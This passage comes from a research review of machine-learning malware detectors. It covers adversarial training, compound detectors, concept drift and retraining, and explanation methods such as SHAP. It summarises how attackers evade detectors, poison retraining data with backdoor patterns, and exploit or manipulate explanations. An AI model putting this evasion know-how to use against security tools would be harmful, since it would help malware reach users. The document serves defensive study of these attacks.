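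The team generated new test packages against the retrained detector, so the attacker could respond to the defence. But the attacker used only the six kinds of rewriting that the detector had trained on, so the 86.8% may not hold against an attacker who uses a different kind.

Adversarial training helped slightly in an 80-day test on 122,398 live PyPI releases, which included malware uploaded by real attackers. With the threshold set for an FPR of 1%, each version of the detector raised 1,210 false alarms. The version with adversarial training found 246 of the 354 malicious releases, and the ordinary one found 242. The training raised the number of disguised packages found from 59 to 65, a gain of 10%, but lowered the number of others found from 183 to 181. The loss of two packages could easily be chance, though the team suspects that the training made the detector focus too much on disguised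 code. The total gain was small partly because only about a quarter of the malicious packages that either version found used any of these disguises.

Even that small gain is probably overstated. The team tried ten versions, adding between 10% and 100% of the rewritten packages to the training data, and picked the 20% version because it did best on the same 80 days of releases used to measure the gain. Arp and colleagues list this kind of tuning on test data as a pitfall. None of the other nine versions beat the ordinary detector, and the one trained on all the rewritten packages found only 146 malicious releases.

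The later 37-day trial is a fairer test, since the team had already settled on 20%. At the same FPR, the ordinary detector found 147 of 216 malicious releases and the adversarially trained one found 153. Adding the packages from the 80-day test to the training data raised these totals to 167 and 180. In both cases, the adversarially trained detector raised slightly fewer false alarms. Adversarial training therefore seems to help a little with live malware, but newer examples alone helped the ordinary detector more.

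### The same detector for a repository and a company

In the same 37-day trial, Montaruli and colleagues tuned the final detector, trained adversarially and on the additional data, for both PyPI's maintainers and a software company whose products use 584 PyPI packages. The table gives the results at four thresholds.

| FPR on PyPI | Malicious releases caught on PyPI, of 216 | False alarms on PyPI | False alarms at the company |
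|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 0 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 2 |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 46 |
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 130 |

Moving from the 1% setting to the 10% setting catches 16 more malicious releases on PyPI and causes 8,371 more false alarms. At the company, the same change causes only 44 more false alarms. At the 10% setting, about 3% of the company's releases trigger false alarms, so the packages it uses apparently look less suspicious than the average upload.

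The team recommends that the maintainers use the 0.1% setting because they could check its false alarms in the 20 minutes a week they can spare. But someone also has to read the alerts that turn out to be correct. At a minute each, all 173 alerts would take about 33 minutes a week, so even this strict threshold may create too much work for volunteers.

The maintainers would also get less robustness than the headline result suggests. The detector caught 86.8% of rewritten packages at a false positive rate of 1%, and a stricter threshold can only lower that share.

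### Speed and robustness in a detector with several components

Commercial antivirus products combine several methods, but their makers keep the details secret. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built an open system of this kind, OBELISK, to study how its parts affect one another.

OBELISK first compares a file with 236 signatures of known malware and a list of known harmless files, which takes hundredths of a second. If nothing matches, a static model examines the file without running it and estimates the probability p that it is malicious. The last component runs the file in an emulator that imitates Windows, and a neural network analyses the record of its behaviour. Emulation takes about eight seconds per file.

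In the standard version, every file that the static model considers benign still goes to the emulator, so the average decision takes at least four seconds. The faster versions use a cut-off δ:

- If p ≤ δ, the file passes at once.
- If p ≥ 1 − δ, the system flags it at once.
- Otherwise the file goes to the emulator.

A larger δ means less emulation. The team tested three designs at twelve values of δ each, plus the standard version, for a total of 37 configurations. All were set to a false positive rate of about 1%.

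Running faster reduced accuracy very little on unmodified files. One of the fastest configurations let a file pass if p was at most 3.7%. Its last component was trained on 3,373 emulation records, while the standard version used 67,611 and needed more than 100 hours of preparation and training. The fast configuration caught about 96% of the malware. Ponte and colleagues judge it the best balance if only accuracy and computation matter.

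The attacks changed the ranking. The team added harmless content to 700 malicious files under four threat models, in which the attacker knew nothing about the system, knew only the signatures, knew only the static model, or knew both. A file counted as missed if any of the available attacks got it past the system. The standard version was the most robust under almost all the threat models, and the design with the reduced training data was the least robust. In the fast configuration, an attacker who got the static model to classify a file as benign evaded the whole system. Files that reached the emulator usually got through too, because the last component had trained on too few examples to stop them. A study that measured only performance would therefore have recommended one of the less robust configurations.

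A moderate cut-off of about 0.3% was a better compromise. At that cut-off, detection under attack in the design with reduced training data was on average less than 10% below that of the standard version. The team recommends the standard version only to operators who can wait several seconds for each decision.

In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when she did. An operator who relies on the higher figure assumes that nobody will extract the signatures, but many products store them on the user's computer.

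The attacks also slowed the system down, because the modified files were larger and more of them went to the emulator. The team plans to study whether attackers could overload a detector this way, which would be an availability violation.

These results probably overstate the system's robustness, because Ponte and colleagues built their attacks against the signatures and the static model, then ran the modified files through the whole system. They did not try to disguise a program's behaviour in the emulator. They also did not adjust files based on the whole system's output, which would have taken too long.

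### Comparing the costs and the assumptions

The table sets each gain beside the attacker it assumes.

| Design | What the attacker knows and can do | Gain under attack | Cost on unmodified files | Computation and expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited weights | Knows the model; changes a limited number of features | Detection falls to 60% after 15 changes, not 2 | Slightly lower detection at 1% FPR | Still a simple model; designers simulate attacks to set the limits |
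| Monotone scoring in MalSets | Knows the model; can only add content | No detected malware evades | F1 of 38.4, not 48.1 | The encoder processes every string; designers need not predict what attackers will add |
| Adversarial training for PyPI | Reads scores; rewrites code in six known ways | 86.8% caught, not 24.3% | No loss on the benchmark; perhaps a small one on undisguised live packages | Designers write and test the rewritings, then attack their own training data |
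| Emulating files that look benign in OBELISK | Knows at most the signatures and static model; adds content | Most robust under almost all threat models | Little change in detection | At least four seconds per file on average |

The gains were measured on different data and against different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the designs. For example, the threat model of MalSets excludes an attacker who hides a web address, because hiding it removes a feature, but adversarial training for PyPI covers this attacker if the training included her method of hiding the address.

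The results show little increase in false alarms because the researchers mostly fixed the false positive rate (FPR). An operator who lowered the threshold to recover the lost detections would get more false alarms instead. These would soon become unmanageable on PyPI but would have been a small burden for the company in the trial.

The expertise required is harder to measure, and none of the four studies reports how many hours its defence took to build. Adversarial training probably needs the most specialist work. The six rewritings are specific to Python, so Montaruli and colleagues would have to adapt them to protect a repository for another programming language.

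## Can detectors keep up as attacks change?

Operators can keep a detector useful for years by continually labelling new files and retraining it. Recent experiments suggest that this alone does little against an attacker who deliberately tries to evade the detector. Concept drift and evasion are easy to confuse because they lower the same scores. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) cites an extreme example of drift, in which 68% of the phishing messages that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

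### How a random split lets a detector learn from the future

Researchers often evaluate a detector by tenfold cross-validation. They divide the data at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the remaining one, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. This works well for data that changes little from year to year, such as photographs of cats, but gives misleading results for malware, which arrives over time and in families of closely related programs.

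Suppose attackers release ten variants of a new family in June. A detector trained in May has seen none of them. If the data is split at random, a detector tested on one variant has already trained on about eight of the other nine, on average, so it only has to recognise a close relative. Splitting the data this way is a form of data snooping, one of Arp and colleagues' ten pitfalls.

A random split is still useful for some purposes, such as Pierazzi and colleagues' evasion test, but it cannot measure how well a detector will do next year.

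### Constraints on time and class ratio

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, asked whether Android malware detection was a solved problem, as published F1 scores of up to 0.99 seemed to suggest. They tested three detectors on 129,000 apps from a span of more than three years and concluded that unrealistic experiments had commonly inflated the scores. An extended study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), also called *TESSERACT*, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. It sets three constraints on a realistic test:

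- C1: Every training file is older than every test file.
- C2: In each test period, the benign and malicious files come from the same dates. If the malware is older than the benign apps, a detector can separate them by spotting recently introduced Android functions, without learning anything about malice.
- C3: The share of malware in the test data is close to the share in real use. Kan and colleagues settled on 10% for Android, where estimates range from about 6% to 16%.

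One of their comparisons shows how much C3 matters. They trained Drebin on data that was 90% malware and tested it on later apps. Its F1 was 0.80 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.39 when 10% were. The difference is almost entirely due to precision, which rises as benign apps become rarer.

A single score over several years also hides when a detector fails. TESSERACT therefore divides the test data into periods, usually months, and summarises the scores as the area under time (AUT). If P₁ to P_N are the scores in N successive months, then

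AUT = [(P₁ + P₂)/2 + (P₂ + P₃)/2 + … + (P_N−1 + P_N)/2] / (N − 1).

For monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, so

AUT = (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.70.

A detector that scored 0.7 every month would have the same AUT, even though an operator would see very different performance from the two in month four. Researchers therefore need to publish the monthly curve as well.

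### Four years without an update

Kan and colleagues trained Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following 48 months. In tenfold cross-validation, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84. Under the three constraints, their area under time (AUT) for F1 was 0.50 and 0.49.

Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in the third and fourth. Over the four years, it missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms.

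These figures describe malware that is now at least eight years old, and they may slightly overstate how well the detectors perform. The team counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as benign if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three engines, which made up about 9% of the source collection and were probably harder to classify.

The original study had suggested that deep learning holds up better over time than simpler methods. Kan and colleagues used four years of test data and found that DeepDrebin did about as well as Drebin overall. DeepDrebin did better mainly in the second year, so a two-year comparison would have favoured it.

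They also tried raising the share of malware in Drebin's training data to 55%, a value they chose using only data from the training year. Missed malware fell to 10,409 apps, but false alarms rose to 12,053. The AUT for F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.51, which counted as an improvement, though probably not for an operator with few analysts to check the extra false alarms.

Drift was slower for Windows and PDF malware. A Windows detector had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months. Its performance dropped in January 2018, a month for which the dataset's creators had deliberately included malware that was harder to detect. A detector of malicious PDF files reached 0.97, but the test covered only ten weeks of 2012, which may be too short for much drift to appear.

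### Detecting drift and choosing files to label

To keep a detector current, its operators must repeatedly detect a change, choose files to examine, get them labeled, retrain the detector and deploy the new version.

Some methods of detecting drift track the detector's mistakes. ADWIN, a common one, keeps a window of recent results, cuts it at different points and compares the averages on either side. If they differ by more than a set amount, it discards the older part. Identifying mistakes requires correct labels for recent files. Other methods need no labels and use statistical tests to check whether recent inputs, or the detector's recent outputs, differ from earlier ones.

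Operators must then decide which files an analyst should examine. In active learning, they pick the files that should improve the detector most, often those it is least certain about. They can also set files aside for review rather than act on doubtful decisions. Kan and colleagues compared the benefits and drawbacks of these choices over the 48 months.

| Monthly routine | Apps labelled for retraining | Apps set aside | AUT, Drebin | AUT, DeepDrebin |
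|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| Label the most uncertain 1% | 1,993 | 0 | 0.632 | 0.651 |
| Label the most uncertain 10% | 20,127 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.753 |
| Label the most uncertain 25% | 50,355 | 0 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Set doubtful decisions aside, no retraining | 0 | 29,391 (Drebin), 35,127 (DeepDrebin) | 0.537 | 0.613 |

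Labelling 1% of the apps brought nearly half the improvement of labelling all of them. Setting doubtful apps aside left analysts with more apps to check than labelling 10% did, and it helped less over the four years. But in the first two years it gave DeepDrebin an AUT of 0.779, about the same as labelling a quarter of the apps.

Kan and colleagues cite an estimate by Miller and colleagues that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. Labelling 10% of the apps in the experiment would mean labelling about 14 a day, and labelling all of them would mean about 138. But the experiment used a small sample of the apps in circulation, so a real app store would need far more labels to reach the same percentages.

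Even full retraining did not restore Drebin to 0.85. Each monthly update trained it on attacks that had already happened, and the next month's attacks included some that were not in the training data.

### Labels that arrive late

Analysts and antivirus companies need time to label a new file, but researchers who simulate retraining often assume that the correct label arrives with it. Ceschin and colleagues cite measurements by Botacin and colleagues, who tracked labels for 30 days on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. The engines took about 19 days to detect most of the threats.

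Ceschin and colleagues tested how such a delay affects a detector that learns continuously from a stream of Android apps. They ran an adaptive random forest with and without ADWIN, and supplied each label a set number of days late. With no delay, ADWIN improved detection a lot. With a one-day delay, the version without ADWIN did better overall, and the precision of the version with ADWIN fell by half.

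The team explains that by the time ADWIN reports a drift, the labelled data available for learning the new situation is already out of date. The loss after one day is strikingly large, and the detector may have owed much of its earlier score to labels for nearly identical apps that had arrived just before. If so, this is another case of learning from information that an operator would not have.

Some researchers avoid waiting for labels by using the detector's own predictions instead. Ceschin and colleagues warn that this leaves the detector open to poisoning. If an attacker gets one malicious file past it, the detector learns at its next update that similar files are benign.

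Most labels in the TESSERACT experiments were old enough to have settled, since antivirus verdicts tend to stabilise after about a year. An operator who retrains every month would have newer, less reliable labels, and would probably see somewhat smaller gains than the table shows.

### Retraining and redeploying

Operators can retrain a detector from scratch on all the data or continue training the existing one on the new files. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) report in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* that neither works well when labels are scarce. They study a third method, which adjusts how the detector represents old and new files.

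Updating the model alone may not be enough, because the feature extractor also goes out of date. An extractor with a fixed vocabulary cannot record a software library that did not exist when the extractor was built. Ceschin and colleagues compared two versions of a detector on almost 350,000 Android apps. When drift was detected, one version updated its classifier but kept its original features, while the other rebuilt both from recent apps. The first had an F1 score of 65.9%, and the second had 75.1%.

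Before redeploying a retrained detector, operators have to set the threshold again for their own users, because a new model produces different scores. They also need to check that it works where it will run. Companies often study malware in a sandbox, an isolated machine where they can run a program for a long time, record much of what it does and analyse the record on large computers. A detector on a user's own computer, or endpoint, has little memory and must decide before the program does harm. Ceschin and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate sandbox and endpoint detectors by different criteria. A model that needs a long record of behaviour might score well on sandbox data but be useless on an endpoint, even if it was retrained recently.

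### Natural drift and deliberate evasion

In natural drift, files change for reasons unrelated to the detector. Android adds functions, developers adopt new libraries, and criminals start new malware families. Some of the people who wrote the malware in any collection will have tried to avoid antivirus products, but none was responding to a detector that researchers trained on that collection years later.

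Kan and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as an artificially induced worst case of concept drift. A detector may handle typical new files and still fail on one designed to evade it.

Retraining helps against evasion only if analysts find the modified malware and label it, as they did in one setting of the MalSets experiment.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines whether ageing detectors also become easier to evade.

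For this longitudinal study, researchers took Android apps from 2008 to 2020, trained seven kinds of model on apps from one year and tested them on apps from later years. They then ran a transfer attack, using small changes calculated to mislead a simple linear model.

Accuracy under attack fell further below its training-year level as the gap between training and testing grew, with a rank correlation between 0.56 and 0.76, depending on the data. Part of that loss is ordinary ageing, because an old detector also makes more mistakes on unmodified files, so the share of correct decisions that the attack reverses is a better measure of vulnerability to evasion. The table compares models trained on a single year with models retrained on all the years available so far.

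| Features and source | Training data | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy under attack | Correct decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and similar declarations, emulator set | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% |
| | All years so far | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% |
| Permissions and similar declarations, real-device set | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% |
| | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
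| Behaviour when run, emulator set | One year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% |
| | All years so far | 60.5% | 57.2% | 3.1% |
| Behaviour when run, real-device set | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% |
| | All years so far | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% |

Retraining on data from all the years raised accuracy under attack for the declared features, and the paper concludes that retraining partly offsets the loss of robustness. But in all four settings, the attack reversed a larger share of correct decisions after retraining, which contradicts the paper's statement that retraining reduced attack success. For the behavioural features, retraining on all the years also lowered accuracy on unmodified apps.

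The exact percentages may not be reliable. If a model classifies 80.7% of apps correctly and an attack reverses 22.2% of those correct decisions, the model should still classify at least 63% correctly, not the reported 49.8%. The mismatch may come from pooling many models and years. The attack also changed only feature values, and nobody built the modified apps.

A second attack method in the same study never succeeded. The researchers traced this to their own rule that altered features must still have possible values, such as whole numbers, which undid most of the changes before they reached the detectors. They rightly don't treat the result as evidence that the detectors are robust.

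### Attacking a detector that adapts

Li and colleagues attacked AdvDA, a Windows detector designed for drift. It turns each program into an image and passes it to a neural network with three parts. A generator extracts features, a classifier uses them to separate malware from benign files, and a discriminator tries to tell old files from new ones. Training minimises

L_old + λ₁ L_new + λ₂ D,

where L_old and L_new are the classification errors on old and new labelled files, D measures how well the discriminator separates the two groups, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. The generator thus learns features that look alike for old and new files, which lets the classifier apply what it learned from the old ones.

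The old malware dated from March to May 2024. From July on, the team updated the detector each month with 500 newly labelled files and tested it on the following month's malware. Each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

The team used two attacks. In the white-box attack, the attacker changes every pixel of the image very slightly, so the changed image may not correspond to any working program. In the black-box attack, called MalGuise, the attacker reads the detector's score and modifies real programs in ways designed to preserve what they do. The team then tried adversarial training with each kind of attack. The table shows averages and, for the pixel attack, uses the weaker of two strengths.

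| Training | Pixel attack succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Loss of detection on unmodified malware | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift adaptation only | 100% | 13% | None | 0.24 |
| On pixel changes to old and new files | 2–5% | No consistent improvement | Up to 8% | 0.90 |
| On MalGuise versions of new malware | 100% | 5% | Up to 4% | 0.76 |
| On MalGuise versions of old and new malware | 100% | 3% | 32–44% | 18.40 |

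Drift adaptation gave no protection against the pixel attack. The MalGuise attack succeeded only 13% of the time, but the team doesn't attribute this to adaptation alone. They suggest that the image network smooths over small local changes. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads a program's raw bytes. All nine models in the study used drift adaptation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the resistance to MalGuise came from it.

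Adversarial training worked only against the kind of attack used in training, and not always. Attacks with pixel changes four times as large as those in training succeeded about 70% of the time at a false positive rate of 2%. Training on the larger changes cut this to about 9%, but it also reduced detection of unmodified malware by 10% to 16%.

The second-to-last column shows how each detector handles drift, because the unmodified malware came from the month after each update. Ceschin and colleagues mention the hope that a model hardened against worst-case inputs will also cope better with natural change. In these results, hardening never clearly improved detection of the next month's malware, and the most compute-intensive form ruined it. Training on MalGuise versions of only the new malware was the sensible compromise against that attack.

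Two choices in the experiment probably make the detectors look better than they are. To compare all nine models fairly, the team attacked only malware that every model had detected (54 to 541 files per test), which left out the borderline cases. Because the benign files had no dates, the team also assumed that benign software stays the same over time, and nobody can check whether the test satisfies constraint C2.

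### Evading and poisoning the drift detector

Many operators use a drift detector to choose which files analysts will read, so malware has to get past both the detector and the classifier. Earlier work by He and colleagues found that drift detectors recognised a high share of modified malware, but the attacker in their experiment did not take the detectors into account. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked the classifier and the drift detector together.

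They tested two drift detectors. CADE compresses each file into a few numbers and finds the centre of the benign files and the centre of the malicious ones. It counts a file as drifted if the file is far from both centres compared with the typical training file. Transcendent measures how well a file fits the class the model assigned it and how poorly it fits the other. In this experiment, it measured fit by the file's distance from the boundary between the classes.

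Analysts read the 500 most drifted files of the month, out of 6,212 Windows files in one dataset and 4,103 Android apps in the other. The attacker succeeded if the classifier labelled her malware benign and the malware was not among those 500 files. She knew a tenth of the original training data, built her own models from it and looked for one fixed set of changes to apply to all her malware. She could add to a file but not remove anything from it.

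Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. On the Windows data, where the attacker could alter only 17 of 2,381 features, her success rate rose from about 78% with the smallest permitted changes to 100% with the largest. When CADE was used alongside the classifier, her success could fall as the changes grew, because very large changes made the files unlike anything in the training data and CADE sent them to an analyst.

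Transcendent was less likely to catch heavily altered files, because such a file can lie far from the benign centre but also far from the boundary, on the benign side, which Transcendent treats as a good fit. An operator who relies on a drift detector for robustness therefore needs to know how it measures drift. An attacker can also respond to CADE by making smaller changes. The experiment altered feature values without building the files, and for the Android apps it assumed that the attacker could add any feature.

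Retraining on drifted files also lets attackers influence what the detector learns. Yang and colleagues simulated a backdoor attack in which the attacker plants a pattern in harmless programs, which analysts then correctly label benign. With 100 such files in the Windows training data, the strongest version of the attack got all malware carrying the pattern past the classifier.

Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the combined attack less successful. CADE must be able to reconstruct files from their compressed form, so it has to keep the poisoned files distinguishable from one another. With many poisoned files, the space near the benign centre filled up, and the retrained model placed files with the pattern further away, where they looked drifted. The effect was strongest in a model that compressed each file to eight numbers.

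This offers an operator little protection, since an attacker can upload fewer files. The experiment exaggerates the attacker's influence in one respect, because every file the operator added during retraining was poisoned. In real use, most added files would come from other people, and the attacker would have to make hers look drifted enough for the operator to select them.

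## Do explanations of a detector's decisions help against an adversary?

Explanations help people find out what a detector has learned, including flaws that an attacker could exploit. There is much less evidence that they help against someone who is trying to evade the detector. Attackers can use explanations too, and can sometimes manipulate them. Researchers have built defences that use explanations to spot altered inputs, but the most recent one has not been tested against an attacker who tries to fool the detector and the explanation at the same time.

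### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

Some models are simple enough for people to read directly. An analyst can use Drebin's weights, for example, to list the features that contributed most to an app's score. A small decision tree is also easy to read. Random forests and neural networks are harder to interpret because one decision may depend on hundreds of trees or many thousands of weights, so researchers explain them by applying a post-hoc (after-the-fact) method to the trained model.

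Some of these methods rank the features by how much they contributed to a decision. Others train a simple surrogate model to imitate the complicated one, either on all inputs or, as in the popular method LIME, only on inputs similar to the one being explained. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision.

Whether people can understand a model doesn't depend only on its type. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK*, a review of explainable models in security, that a decision tree is readable only if it is small, and that replacing feature names with numbers makes even a simple model opaque. Visualisation may not help. One tool lets malware analysts follow the paths through about 100 decision trees, which hardly makes the decision clearer. Post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. Different ranking methods often disagree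 about the same decision, so some rankings must misrepresent what the model does.

### How SHAP divides a score among features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of the most common post-hoc methods. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's score for the input being explained and its average score.

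Suppose a phishing detector uses two features: whether a page sends passwords to another domain, and how old the page's own domain is. Its average score is 0.2, and it gives one particular page 0.9. To find out what the score would be if the model knew only one of the features, SHAP fills in the other with values from a background sample of pages and averages the results. Say that this gives the following scores:

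| What the model knows about the page | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.2 |
| Only where the passwords go | 0.5 |
| Only the domain's age | 0.3 |
| Both features | 0.9 |

The password feature adds 0.3 if the model receives it first and 0.6 if it receives it second. Its SHAP value is the average, 0.45. The domain's age adds 0.1 if received first and 0.4 if received second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. Adding the two SHAP values to the average score gives the page's score, 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.9.

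For a model with M features, the general rule is

f(x) = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M,

where c₀ is the average score and each c_i is what feature i adds, averaged over every order in which the model could learn the features. Thirty features have about 2.7 × 10³² orders, so software either estimates the values or uses shortcuts. A version called TreeSHAP can calculate them exactly for decision trees.

SHAP values depend on the background sample, and they describe only the model. A high value for the domain's age means that this detector treats new domains as suspicious, whether or not that is sensible. A SHAP value also doesn't measure how much the score would fall if somebody changed the feature. In the example, the password feature has a value of 0.45, but removing it would lower the score by 0.6.

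### Seventy-five studies, and whom the explanations were for

Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers, most published since 2014, and chose 75 as representative examples. At least two researchers read each paper independently. They recorded who the explanations were meant for (users such as analysts, model designers, or adversaries) and which of four purposes they were meant to serve: helping users make decisions, checking the model, checking the explanations themselves, or attacking.

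Of the 75 studies, 58% aimed mainly to help users, but only 14% included a user study, with a median of eight participants. In 17 papers, the researchers didn't specify whom the explanations were for, and in six they assumed that the same person would design the model and use it. An analyst usually has different expertise from a designer, so an explanation that suits one may be useless to the other. The team picked the studies by hand, so these figures are rough, but eight participants is very few for research that is mostly meant to help people.

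Only 22.3% of the cases supported designers, and Nadeem and colleagues think designers have more to gain. They demonstrate this on a public dataset of more than 66 million network connections, about 2% of which came from machines infected with malware. They trained a model of many decision trees, which reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, and explained 140 of its decisions. SHAP showed the model relied heavily on the ports used and the time at which a connection started. The start time is a timestamp, so every future connection will have a value absent from the training data. Like the app stores in Arp and colleagues' experiment, it separates the classes in the dataset without indicating an attack.

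The team also trained a single decision tree with nine nodes, which reached 83.6%, about three percentage points lower. Anyone could see by looking at the tree that it too relied on the start time, so this built-in explanation exposed the same flaw. But a designer who worries about adversaries needs to do more than remove spurious features. She would also like to know which features attackers can't tamper with, and Nadeem and colleagues think how explanations could reveal that is still an open problem.

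A designer who relies on explanations also needs to know whether they are right. Nadeem and colleagues recommend criteria that Warnecke and colleagues, and later Ganz and colleagues, proposed for security:

- Descriptive accuracy: if a tester removes the features that the explanation names, the score should change.
- Sparsity: the explanation picks out few enough features for a person to read.
- Completeness: the method gives a usable explanation for every input.
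- Stability: repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation.
- Efficiency: the method is fast enough for the work at hand.
- Robustness: an attacker can't easily manipulate the explanation.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) reports that Warnecke and colleagues found substantial differences in quality between explanation methods and between types of model. A designer therefore can't assume that a method that worked on another detector will work on hers. An explanation could also meet all six criteria without helping anyone make a better decision, and only a test with people can show whether it helps.

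### Do explanations improve analysts' work?

The best figures come from *ContextBuddy* (2025), a system that learns which background information analysts consult when they investigate alerts. It suggests this information for new alerts and explains its suggestions. In a user study, participants who weren't professional analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and took 24% less time with the system. But they received the extra information along with the explanations, so the explanations may account for little of the improvement.

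*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect, because each participant worked with four styles of explanation. Besides accuracy, speed, workload and trust, the study recorded how often people changed their initial judgement after reading an explanation. This is useful to measure because an explanation that never changes anyone's judgement can't improve decisions. But people can also change from a right answer to a wrong one, so the changes mean little unless researchers check whether the new answers are correct. The recommendations came from a fixed template, which kept the comparison consistent but makes it less informative about real detectors, because their mistakes don't follow a template.

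According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), analysts may trust a system too much or too little when it ranks or suppresses alerts without giving reasons. The survey also reports that explanations often fail to help because they are poorly integrated into analysts' tools, don't match the concepts analysts use, or slow down a live investigation. Nadeem and colleagues mention that analysts needed up to a full day to get used to even a simple tool that plotted a model's errors and listed the most unusual events.

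Language models might help by turning a list of features into ordinary sentences. The survey cites work by Kaneko and colleagues in which analysts rated such explanations as more accurate and more useful than a baseline model's output. Ratings are weaker evidence than correct decisions, because a fluent explanation can convince analysts even when it is wrong. If an attacker can influence the explanation, an analyst who trusts it is worse off than one who ignores it.

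### What attackers can learn from explanations

In the phishing example, suppose the detector flags any page that scores 0.4 or more. The SHAP values show the phisher that the destination of the passwords matters more than the domain's age. If she made the destination look ordinary, the score would drop to about 0.3 and the page would pass. If she made only the domain's age look ordinary, the score would be about 0.5 and the page would still be flagged.

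Nadeem and colleagues review several attacks that use explanations. Demetrio and colleagues used an explanation method to find that changing a few bytes in a malware file's header was enough to evade a detector. Severi and colleagues used SHAP to choose the pattern for a backdoor in malware detectors, and their attack succeeded up to three times as often as one that didn't use explanations. Kuppa and Le-Khac used counterfactual explanations to copy a model and design poisoned training data.

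An operator can hide the explanations from outsiders, which probably helps against attackers who learn little from the detector's answers alone. It does not stop an attacker who has a copy of the detector or has trained a similar model, because she can compute explanations herself. Explanations therefore add the most danger when the detector is secret but attackers can see its explanations, for example when a security product shows customers the reason for every alert and attackers can become customers.

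### How attackers can manipulate explanations

Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK*, review about 30 papers that attack post-hoc explanations. They distinguish adversaries who can change only the input, those who can change the model, and those who control the whole system, including the part that produces the explanation. They also classify attacks by what happens to the label and to the explanation:

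| Type of attack | Label | Explanation | What it could mean for an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-preserving | Changes | Stays similar | Malware passes and its explanation gives no sign of tampering |
| Prediction-preserving | Stays the same | Changes | The alert is correct, but she investigates the wrong part of the file |
| Dual | Changes | Changes | Malware passes with a convincing but false reason |

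An attacker who can alter only a small part of a picture has to make that part strongly influence the model's decision, so an explanation method would normally highlight it and reveal the attack. Subramanya and colleagues penalized this highlighting in their search for alterations, and found altered pictures that fooled the model while the explanation drew no attention to the altered region. Noppel and colleagues put a backdoor in a model that made its explanations misleading only when an input contained a hidden trigger. Such a model has to stay about as accurate as the original, or somebody would notice before deployment. A company that controls the whole system can also hide a biased model by showing explanations from a fairer one.

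Several of these demonstrations use images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Problem-space constraints would make the same attacks harder to carry out with malware. The review doesn't measure how much harder, which depends on the detector.

Defending against manipulation requires a definition of a robust explanation. In one common version, if x and x′ are inputs that get the same label, and h(x) and h(x′) are their explanations, then

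distance(x, x′) ≤ δ implies distance(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ ε.

In words, a small change to the input must not change the explanation much. The definition includes the condition about the label because "why is this file malicious?" and "why is it benign?" have different answers. Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use the same term for different definitions, so two claims of robust explanations may not be comparable.

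This definition also leaves out explanation-preserving attacks, in which the label changes. Noppel and Wressnegger note that definitions of robustness may conflict when adversaries have different goals. For example, an analyst wants explanations that barely change when someone alters the input slightly, but a defence that detects altered inputs by their unusual explanations needs those explanations to change. Noppel and Wressnegger still hope that explanations could become an effective tool against attacks if adversaries couldn't manipulate them. Adversaries can manipulate the explanations that current methods produce, and *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, raises similar concerns.

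### How explanations shift when phishing and intrusion data change

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, measured such shifts in two small neural networks, one for phishing and one for network intrusions. They changed every feature by at most 0.3 standard deviations. The phishing network's accuracy fell from about 91% to 30% under the more damaging of two attacks. They then calculated each feature's drift, the average size of the change in its SHAP value, for 256 test inputs from each dataset.

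They report that the features to which the networks were most sensitive also drifted most, and conclude that robustness and explainability fail together. (The examples they name for phishing don't actually overlap: insecure forms and dashes in the address are among the sensitive features, and percentages of external links among the drifting ones.) Some such link would exist even if nothing had gone wrong with the explanations. In a model that only adds up weighted features, the SHAP value of a feature is

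c_i = w_i × (x_i − the average of feature i).

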